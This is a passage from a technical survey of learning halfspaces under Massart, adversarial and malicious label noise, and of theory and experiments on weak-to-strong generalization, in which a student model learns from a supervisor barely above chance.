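Suppose the supervisor is always right on 2 percent of inputs and flips a coin on the other 98 percent. It is right 51 percent of the time overall, so OPT is 0.49. Random guessing achieves OPT + 0.01, so the student needs an ε smaller than 0.01. With ε = 0.002, the hypothesis is wrong on at most a tenth of the inputs the supervisor knows, but the guarantee doesn't cover the others. A halfspace that fits the known inputs must be close to the target if those inputs lie all along the target's hyperplane, but very different halfspaces fit equally well if they are all far from it on one side. A supervisor who is right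 51 percent of the time on every input has the same average accuracy, but a student can recover the whole target from its labels.

### What a margin buys

A margin is a different kind of assumption, which keeps inputs away from the target's hyperplane but doesn't restrict their distribution otherwise. Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin*, give an algorithm called Perspectron that needs about 1/(ρ²ε²) examples for a margin ρ. This matches the best polynomial-time algorithms they know of for random classification noise. For ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.0002, it is 2.5 billion, compared with about 10¹⁵ for the cutting-plane method of Chen and colleagues. (Both figures leave out constants and logarithms.)

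FilterTron trains on one slab of inputs near its current hyperplane at a time, so it has to wait for examples that fall in the slab. Perspectron uses every example, with weight 1/(|w·x| + ρ). With λ = η, the expected LeakyReLU loss at x is (err(x) − η)|w·x|, where err(x) is the label error of w at x. Dividing by |w·x| therefore makes the average loss equal to the overall label error of w minus η. This is positive whenever w is worse than the guarantee, while the target's loss is never positive under any weighting, so each step moves w towards the target on average. Adding ρ to the denominator keeps inputs very close to the current hyperplane from getting enormous weights, and the argument still works because of the margin.

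The algorithm still guarantees only a label error of η + ε. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite the SQ lower bounds as strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can reach OPT + ε in general.

A margin doesn't rule out all the hard instances. The targets in Chen and colleagues' lower bound are ANDs of a few bits, whose margins shrink only polynomially. For example, an AND of 3 out of 100 bits has a margin of about 0.04. The smooth loss works for Gaussian inputs because enough of them always fall at both ends of the band around a wrong candidate, and a margin doesn't guarantee this.

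If the student knows how the noise bound falls with distance from the target's hyperplane, Chandrasekaran and colleagues can replace η in the guarantee with the average of that bound. This version needs about 1/(ρ²ε⁴) examples. The guarantee is then much better for a supervisor who may be close to guessing near the boundary but is reliable far from it than for one who may be close to guessing everywhere.

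### Noise that falls with distance from the boundary

Mazumdar and colleagues show that the way noise varies with distance can matter more than its total amount. Their method estimates the direction of a biased Gaussian target by averaging the inputs with the rarer label. Let g(u) be the flip probability at distance u from the target's hyperplane, which is at distance t from the origin. If L is the length of the averaged vector, then

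P(rarer label) × L = (1 − 2g(0)) × φ(t) + E[−g′(u)],

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and g′ is the slope of g. The first term comes from the jump in the labels at the hyperplane, and the second from the gradual fall in noise on either side of it. Noise that is the same everywhere leaves only the first term.

For example, take a target that is negative on 1 percent of inputs, and two supervisors who each mislabel about 41 percent. The first flips every label with the same probability, and L is about 0.012. The second misreads each input's distance from the hyperplane, with Gaussian error of standard deviation 10. Its labels at the boundary are coin flips, but L is about 0.095. The first supervisor's student needs about 60 times as many examples as the second's to find the direction equally well.

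The noise can fall very slowly, for instance logarithmically, as long as it doesn't stay nearly constant over long distances. The method then finds the direction from about d/b examples, the same rate as with correct labels.

Mazumdar and colleagues also combine two supervisors. The student first finds an approximate direction using labels from careful annotators, who err mostly on ambiguous inputs, and then refines it using labels with random classification noise. When b is close to ε, this takes about d/ε examples labeled by the careful annotators and d/ε + 1/ε² with random noise. The best known fast learner that uses only the randomly noisy labels requires about d/ε² examples. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, combining the supervisors reduces the total from about 100 million examples to 2 million.

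These results need Gaussian inputs. For other log-concave distributions, the average of the inputs with the rarer label can point away from the target's direction, so the method would need a correction.

### Adversarial label noise with Gaussian inputs

Gaussian inputs help much less against an adversary who can choose exactly which labels are wrong. The best known method for reaching OPT + ε fits a polynomial to the labels and needs about d^(1/ε²) examples, ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent. An SQ lower bound matches this. At ε = 0.1, the exponent is about 100, compared with log(1/ε) ≈ 2.3 for Massart noise with η = 1/2. Polynomial-time algorithms can reach a constant multiple of OPT, but when OPT = 0.49, even a guarantee of 1.03 · OPT is worse than random guessing.

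*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* shows that if the Learning with Errors (LWE) problem takes nearly exponential time, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a label error of OPT + 1/(log d)^(1/2+c), for any c > 0, even when the hyperplane passes through the origin.

In the hard instance, narrow stripes perpendicular to a secret direction alternate between positive and negative labels, with slightly blurred edges. The Gaussian density falls with distance from the origin, so each stripe contains slightly more inputs than the next one out. A halfspace whose boundary runs through the origin along the stripes matches the innermost stripe on each side, so it agrees with slightly more than half of the labels. If the stripes are 0.1 standard deviations wide and the blurring is negligible, it agrees with about 52 percent. Without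 the secret direction, the labels look like coin flips, and an efficient algorithm for distinguishing them from coin flips would solve LWE. Massart noise with this halfspace as the target doesn't allow such labels, because half of the stripes would have the wrong label nearly every time.

Smoothed learning replaces OPT with an easier benchmark, which is the lowest label error that any halfspace achieves when a random Gaussian shift of size σ moves each input before the halfspace labels it. The training labels stay the same. With correct labels, Gaussian inputs and a hyperplane through the origin, a shift of σ = 0.1 raises the target's error from 0 to 3.2 percent. In the stripe example, a shift much wider than a stripe removes almost all of the halfspace's advantage over guessing, so the learner can meet the benchmark by guessing.

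Even this easier goal is costly when σ is small. The best known algorithm has an exponent of about log(1/ε)/σ². Diakonikolas and Kane (2026), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning*, prove that SQ algorithms need at least

d^Ω(1/σ² + log(1/ε))

examples' worth of precision, or exponentially many queries, even for Gaussian inputs and whenever σ is at least ε. At σ = 0.1, 1/σ² is again 100. The smoothed goal is therefore much cheaper only if the student accepts a shift much larger than ε.

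### Checking the assumptions

All of these guarantees can fail if the inputs or the noise violate the assumptions, and the student may not notice. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan introduced testable learning in 2023 to deal with this. A testable learner either rejects the data or accepts them and outputs a hypothesis, and it must meet two conditions:

- Whatever the data, it accepts and outputs a hypothesis with label error above OPT + ε with probability at most δ. Here OPT is the lowest label error of any rule in the class.
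- If the assumptions hold, it accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

If the learner accepts, its hypothesis fits the labels about as well as any rule in the class, whether or not the inputs are Gaussian. Acceptance doesn't bound the target error, however. If a supervisor consistently follows the wrong halfspace, its labels contain no noise relative to that halfspace, so the learner has to accept them and learn the wrong rule.

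*An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* (2023) builds on the smooth loss from 2020. Its algorithm, for hyperplanes through the origin, assumes Massart noise and tests whether the inputs meet its distributional assumptions. It runs in time polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/(1 − 2η). Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms*, gave the first efficient test that also checks the noise assumption. Their algorithm runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε for Gaussian inputs, hyperplanes through the origin and any fixed η below 1/2.

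*Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* extends this to hyperplanes anywhere. It runs the 2021 learner to get a candidate h and cuts the space into thin slices parallel to h's hyperplane. It then makes three checks:

1. Each slice contains about as many inputs as it would under a Gaussian distribution.
2. The low-degree averages of the inputs within each slice match those of a Gaussian.
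3. For every low-degree polynomial p, the average of y × h(x) × p(x)² within each slice is at least about (1 − 2η) times the average of p(x)².

The third check tests whether the labels fit a different rule better in some places. If h is the target and the noise is Massart, y × h(x) averages at least 1 − 2η at every input, so h passes the check for any p. Within a slice, h gives every input the same label, so a rival halfspace differs from h on one side of a single boundary. Polynomials that are never negative, which are sums of squares, can closely approximate that region. If the check finds no such polynomial for which the labels fit the rival better, the rival's label error can't be much lower than that of h.

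Checking the noise takes a lot of computation when the supervisor is weak. The exponent of d in this algorithm's running time grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², and the same paper proves a nearly matching SQ lower bound for targets close to unbiased. At η = 0.49, 1/(1 − 2η)² is 2,500, whereas a student that assumes the noise condition without checking it can learn a halfspace through the origin in time polynomial in 1/(1 − 2η).

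The table compares the costs for Gaussian inputs and hyperplanes through the origin, without constants and logarithmic factors in the exponents.

| Label noise | Cost if the student trusts the assumptions | Cost if it checks them |
|---|---|---|
| Massart, fixed η below 1/2 | Polynomial in d and 1/ε | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Massart, η = 1/2 | d^(log(1/ε)) × 2^poly(1/ε) | d^(1/ε²) |
| Adversarial | d^(1/ε²) | d^(1/ε²) |

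Goel and colleagues suggest using their test to choose an algorithm. If the faster Massart learner accepts, there is no need to run the slower one for adversarial noise.

They show that at η = 1/2, checking is as hard as learning under adversarial noise, even if every label is a fair coin flip. Learning from coin flips is trivial because every hypothesis has a label error of 1/2. But a testable learner must accept coin flips and certify that no halfspace does better. Given the striped labels instead, it must either reject them or find a halfspace that does nearly as well as the hidden one. A fast testable learner could therefore distinguish the striped labels from coin flips, which would contradict the same hardness assumption.

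## What a supervisor barely above chance lets a student recover

A supervisor that is right 51 percent of the time could fit several of the noise models above. Suppose the target is a halfspace in many dimensions, and the student has unlimited labels but must succeed for every marginal distribution. The table gives the lowest target error the student can guarantee.

| What "51 percent accurate" means | Unlimited computing time | Polynomial time |
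|---|---|---|
| Every label is right with probability 0.51 (random classification noise) | As close to 0 as it likes | As close to 0 as it likes |
| Each input's label is right with probability at least 0.51 (Massart noise) | As close to 0 as it likes | Between 49% and 50% |
| An adversary chooses which 49% of inputs get a wrong label (adversarial label noise) | 49% | About 50% |
| An adversary replaces 49% of the examples (malicious noise) | 48% | About 50% |

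The limits in the last column apply to efficient statistical query (SQ) algorithms.

Massart noise shows the largest gap between the two columns. The η + ε guarantee of the known fast algorithms allows a target error of up to 96 percent, which is worse than the 50 percent guaranteed by random guessing. Under the SQ lower bound, no efficient SQ algorithm can beat random guessing by more than about one percentage point.

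The 48 percent for malicious noise comes from the formula ½ · β/(1 − β) and requires a randomized hypothesis. A deterministic hypothesis may be wrong on up to 96 percent of inputs.

Daniely showed that efficient SQ algorithms can't do noticeably better than guessing under adversarial label noise, even if very few labels are wrong. The same data can arise from malicious noise if the correctly labelled examples are the clean distribution and the few wrong ones are the adversary's replacements. An efficient SQ student therefore can't do noticeably better than guessing on the clean inputs, even when the adversary replaces far fewer than the 49 percent of examples it is allowed to.

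If the inputs are Gaussian and the hyperplane passes through the origin, a fast student can also recover the target under Massart noise. These assumptions aren't enough against an adversary who controls 49 percent of the labels or examples. The adversary only needs two halfspaces that disagree on nearly all inputs, and two with nearly opposite weight vectors still do.

### Two targets behind the same labels

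The 49 percent for adversarial label noise follows from this argument. Suppose two possible targets, f₁ and f₂, disagree on a fraction D ≤ 0.98 of inputs. If no single input is too common, we can split the inputs on which they disagree into two parts of equal probability. The supervisor follows f₁ on one part and f₂ on the other, and gives their shared answer everywhere else.

These labels differ from each of f₁ and f₂ on a fraction D/2 of inputs. Since D/2 is at most 0.49, the supervisor is right on at least 51 percent of inputs whichever rule is the target. If its accuracy has to be exactly 51 percent, it can also give wrong answers on some inputs where f₁ and f₂ agree.

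The student sees the same labels in both cases, so it produces the same hypothesis h. Wherever the two targets disagree, h must differ from one of them. Therefore

P[h ≠ f₁] + P[h ≠ f₂] ≥ D,

and h has an error of at least D/2 under one of the targets. The inequality also holds on average for a hypothesis that flips coins. More data or computing time makes no difference.

At D = 0.98 the bound is 0.49, which is also the error of a student that repeats the supervisor's answers, so no training method can guarantee a lower error than copying. The halfspace that disagrees with the fewest labels can be much worse. It may differ from the labels on 49 percent of inputs, and the labels may differ from the target on a different 49 percent, so it could be wrong on 98 percent.

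A student can do better if it knows that the candidates are close together. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian and the student knows that the target's weight vector is within 18 degrees of a particular direction. The halfspace with that direction has an error of at most 18/180, or 10 percent. Two candidates on opposite sides of it can be 36 degrees apart, which makes D equal to 0.2, so no student can guarantee an error below 10 percent. The student does far better than its supervisor, but all of the improvement comes from what it knew beforehand, since the labels add nothing in the worst case.

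Labels with badly placed errors can still be informative when the candidates are far apart. If D is above 0.98, no labelling can be within 0.49 of both targets. A student choosing between a rule and its exact opposite can therefore identify the target with certainty from a supervisor that is right on 51 percent of inputs.

Parity rules on uniformly random bits are an intermediate case. With labels coded as +1 and −1, a parity rule that matches 51 percent of the labels has a correlation of 0.02 with them. Different parity rules are uncorrelated with each other, so the squares of their correlations with the labels add up to 1. At most 1/0.02² = 2,500 parity rules can therefore match 51 percent of the labels. With 100 bits, the supervisor reduces about 10³⁰ candidates to 2,500, and 18 correct labels would then be enough to pick out the target with 99 percent confidence. Without the supervisor,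 the student would need about 107. (Finding the 2,500 by trying every rule would be infeasible, so this concerns only what the labels reveal in principle.)

### Do real supervisors make random errors?

A trained model that always gives its most likely answer is a fixed function of the input. Its flip probability is 0 where it is right and 1 where it is wrong, so it meets Massart's condition only if it never makes a mistake. Asking it the same question 2,500 times produces the same answer every time, so a majority vote can't correct its mistakes.

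Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, make this point about training one model on the outputs of another, and add that the Tsybakov condition fails too. If 49 percent of inputs have a flip probability of 1, the share of inputs with a small edge doesn't shrink to zero as that condition requires.

If all we know about a fixed supervisor is that it is 51 percent accurate, its errors count as adversarial label noise. This holds even if nobody placed the errors maliciously, because the two-target argument applies whenever the student can't rule out an unlucky placement of them.

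There are circumstances in which a student may reasonably treat errors as random:

- The supervisor samples its answers. A language model can draw each answer at random from its own probabilities, and the flip probability at an input is then the chance that it draws the wrong one.
- Each label comes from a different annotator, drawn at random from a large pool. The flip probability is the share of the pool that would get that input wrong. If one annotator labels the whole dataset, the errors are a fixed function again.
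- The errors depend on something the student can't see. Two inputs that look identical to the student may then get different labels. This is less plausible when the student is the more capable of the two and sees everything its supervisor sees.

Massart noise requires the correct answer to be the more likely one at every input, so random errors alone aren't enough. A misconception that most annotators share violates this condition no matter how annotators are sampled.

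The damage can be limited, though. Suppose a supervisor samples its answers and is right with probability 0.4 on a tenth of inputs and about 0.522 on the rest, for an average of 0.51. With enough labels, a student can learn the supervisor's more common answer at each input and be wrong on 10 percent of inputs, while the supervisor is wrong 49 percent of the time. A student restricted to halfspaces may do worse, because the rule that gives the more common answer need not be a halfspace.

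### A self-training guarantee based on Massart noise

*Self-Training of Halfspaces with Generalization Guarantees under Massart Mislabeling Noise Model* (Hadjadj, Amini and colleagues, 2021) applies the Massart model to a supervisor that is a fixed function. In self-training, a student learns from a few labelled examples, labels more inputs itself, and trains again on these pseudo-labels. The paper's algorithm pseudo-labels only inputs far enough from its current hyperplane, and builds a list of halfspaces much like the decision list of the 2019 Massart algorithm. Hadjadj et al. claim that the list's label error is close to OPT with high probability, and no higher than that of the halfspace trained on the original labels alone.

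The paper's definition of noise requires only that η(x) average less than 1/2, whereas Massart noise requires a bound below 1/2 at every x. A supervisor that is always wrong on 49 percent of inputs and always right on the rest therefore fits the paper's definition but not Massart's. The claim about pseudo-labels also bounds only their average error. Each pseudo-label is the sign of w·x, so its flip probability is 0 or 1. The errors aren't independent, since they all come from the same w. If w puts a whole cluster of inputs on the wrong side, every pseudo-label in that cluster is wrong, and more unlabelled data from the cluster only adds more wrong labels.

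The claimed guarantee would also be surprising given the SQ lower bounds, since the algorithm uses gradient descent and, according to the paper, runs in polynomial time.

Two steps in the proof look responsible. The algorithm minimises the perceptron loss over all weight vectors w of length at most 1. This loss is |w·x| on misclassified examples and zero on the others. The zero vector has zero loss, so a loss close to the minimum does not by itself imply accuracy. To get from loss to error, the proof then assumes that the threshold distance is about equal to the length of the longest remaining input. Since w has length at most 1, this can be true only if the inputs beyond the threshold all lie close to one of two opposite points.

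Self-training did improve accuracy in the experiments, though the Massart model doesn't explain why. On a banknote dataset with 10 labelled examples, average accuracy over 20 trials was 69.4 percent for a halfspace trained on the labels alone and 77.2 percent with self-training. With 100 labelled examples, self-training raised the average from 89.4 to 90.8 percent.

### Equal accuracy, very different students

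In an early experiment with language models, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) directly tested how much the placement of errors matters. They trained a small supervisor model on correct labels, used its predictions to label new examples, and trained a larger student model from the GPT-4 family on those examples. They measured the share of the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2.

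In an appendix, Burns and colleagues replaced the supervisor's labels with synthetic ones. They started from correct labels and flipped enough of them to match the weak model's accuracy on each dataset. The flipped labels were

- random ones,
- those of the longest inputs,
- those of the shortest inputs,
- those on which a strong model trained on correct labels was least confident, or
- those that this strong model got right with the most confidence.

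Although every set of labels was as accurate as the weak model's own, the students' results varied widely. Students trained on labels with random errors often kept improving throughout training, since they learned the correct pattern without learning the errors. When the errors were on the longest inputs, students quickly learned to reproduce them. Students trained on the weak model's own labels often improved at first and then began to copy its mistakes.

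A simpler experiment in the same appendix compares random with systematic errors. The students and supervisors were both linear classifiers that answered science questions using the internal features of a GPT-4-family model. The supervisors used only some of these features, so a student could reproduce its supervisor exactly. These students were hardly more accurate than their supervisors. When Burns and colleagues instead flipped correct labels at random to match the supervisors' accuracy, the students became substantially more accurate than their labels.

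They then combined random and systematic errors by randomly flipping some labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The student recovered roughly the accuracy this supervisor had before the flips. Training removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as expected if a student learns the answer its supervisor gives more often.

The most extreme test included the weak model's answer in each question, which made copying trivial. The recovered share of the gap fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Adding a training term that rewards confident predictions had raised the share to about 0.8 on the original tasks, but the share reached only 0.046 on average when the questions included the weak model's answers.

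The experiments used 2023 models, and the labels were as accurate as the weak model that produced them, not 51 percent accurate. The experiments show that label accuracy doesn't determine what a student learns, but they don't show how much a student learns when the labels are barely better than chance.

Later work found a similar pattern without synthetic labels. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained 12 pairs of openly available models on 15 tasks. Before training, they measured how much more the supervisor's and student's mistakes overlapped than their accuracies would predict. The students gained more when the overlap was smaller, with a correlation of −0.85. Controlling for differences in accuracy weakens the correlation to −0.35.

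The supervisors in this study were well above chance, with an average accuracy of about 79 percent. Training raised the students' accuracy from 75 to 82.5 percent. Some of the gain came from questions that the supervisor got wrong. Among those that a student trained on correct labels got right, the weakly supervised student answered 72 percent correctly. Goel and colleagues also found, across 130 language models, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that continues, students may have less to gain from such supervisors, although the study shows only correlations.

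### Choosing between supervisors

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyses how a student should choose or combine several supervisors. It assumes numerical labels, accuracy measured by squared error, and a linear student. Such a student inherits the part of a supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the student can represent the largest component of the error.

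The student can't tell from the supervisors' answers alone which case it is in. Li and Cai show this with inputs of three independent coin flips u, z and v, each +1 or −1. One supervisor answers 2u + z + v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z.

| Target | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −(u/2 + v) | 11.25 | 8.25 |

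The data are identical under both targets, but training makes the answers worse under one and better under the other. As with the two halfspaces, no amount of further data from the supervisor helps. If a second supervisor answers −2u + z − v, the best weights for the two supervisors are 5/8 and 3/8 under one target, and 3/8 and 5/8 under the other.

Correct labels resolve the ambiguity, and the student may not need many. The number needed depends on how many supervisors there are and how different the resulting students would be, not on the dimension of the student's representation. The analysis doesn't cover classification or students whose features change during training, so it can't be applied directly to the language-model experiments.

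### What theories of weak-to-strong generalization assume

To prove that a student will outperform a fixed supervisor, a theory has to exclude the unlucky placements of errors. Lang and colleagues do this with assumptions about neighbouring inputs. Two texts might be neighbours if one paraphrases the other. A student is robust at an input if it gives the same label to all of the input's neighbours.

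Their main condition, called expansion, has two parameters, c and q. Within one true class, it applies to each set U of inputs that the supervisor labels correctly and that the student's possible hypotheses can produce. If U makes up a fraction p of the correctly labelled inputs, and p is greater than q, then U's neighbours must include more than a fraction cp of the wrongly labelled ones. A robust student then can't copy many of the supervisor's mistakes without also getting their correctly labelled neighbours wrong.

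If α is the supervisor's error rate on the class, the theorem gives

target error ≤ 2α/(1 − 2α) × N + label error + α(1 − 3c/2),

where N is the share of inputs at which the student isn't robust. It requires q to be below ¾(1 − 2α). The student must also disagree with the supervisor, or fail to be robust, on at most a fraction (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of inputs. A perfect student disagrees with the supervisor on a fraction α of inputs, so even a perfect student meets this requirement only if c is large enough.

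| Supervisor's error α | q must be below | Factor multiplying N | Smallest c for a perfect student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.585 | 0.28 | No minimum |
| 0.33 | 0.255 | 1.9 | 0.66 |
| 0.49 | 0.015 | 49 | 0.99 |

At α = 0.49, failing to be robust on just 1 percent of inputs adds 49 percentage points to the bound.

The conditions can still hold when the supervisor is this close to chance. Suppose the inputs form groups of paraphrases, the supervisor is right on 51 percent of each group, and the student always gives a whole group the same label. Any set U the student can produce then has the same share of the correctly labelled inputs as its neighbours have of the wrongly labelled ones, so c can be as close to 1 as necessary. This is in effect Massart's condition applied to groups, with each group taking the place of repeated labels for a single input. It requires a fixed supervisor's errors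 to be spread as evenly as random ones would be. Even then, the bound for a perfect student is only about 25 percent.

The experiments in the paper used supervisors well above chance. Lang and colleagues classified film reviews as positive or negative, with a supervisor that only compared how often the words "incredible" and "horrible" appeared. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pre-trained text representation. On negative reviews, the supervisor's error was 11 percent, the measured c was 0.85, and the student's error was at most 4 percent in five training runs. On positive reviews, the supervisor's error was 33 percent, c was 0.50, and the student's error was as high as 35 percent. The student therefore did not reliably correct its supervisor on positive reviews, even though the supervisor was still well above chance.

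Other theories measure squared error instead of counting mistakes. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) relates the student's gain to its disagreement with the supervisor. For a linear student that can represent the target, the gain equals the average squared disagreement. This can hold when the supervisor is near chance, but it guarantees little about yes-or-no answers.

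Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, the supervisor is wrong on 49 percent of inputs, and its errors are unrelated to anything the student can represent. The student that best fits the supervisor's labels outputs 0.02 times the target. The squared error falls from 1.96 for the supervisor to 0.96 for the student, though always answering 0 would give 1. The student's output still has the correct sign on every input. But a student that outputs +0.2 or −0.2 and has the wrong sign on 40 percent of inputs also has a squared error of 0.96, so a guarantee in squared error can't distinguish the two.

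Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find a much larger gain for two-layer networks whose first layer is random. For certain targets, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's. This is a great improvement when the teacher's error is small but a slight one when it is near 1, since squaring 0.98 gives 0.96.

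*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a student's error can't be far below its supervisor's unless the two disagree substantially. But the training objective rewards agreement. This conflict is greatest when the supervisor is near chance. If the supervisor is wrong on 49 percent of inputs, a student with a target error of 1 percent must disagree with it on at least 48 percent of them. Training counts these disagreements as errors, though the student is right in most of them.

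Some theories rely on the student having better regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study teachers and students that both use ridge regression, which penalises large weights. The student can improve on a teacher that used too small a penalty. If the teacher's penalty was already optimal or too large, the student can't do better with any strength of the same kind of penalty. It can still outperform the teacher with a penalty better suited to the target, or if it learned features in pre-training that the teacher lacks. In the last case, the teacher only has to supply the easy part of the task, so its overall accuracy could be low.

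*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) analyses a teacher whose labels approach random guesses as the problem size grows. The inputs are Gaussian and vary much more in a few directions than in the rest, and the student's representation suits the target better than the teacher's does. Depending on the setup's parameters, the student either generalises or also ends up guessing at random.
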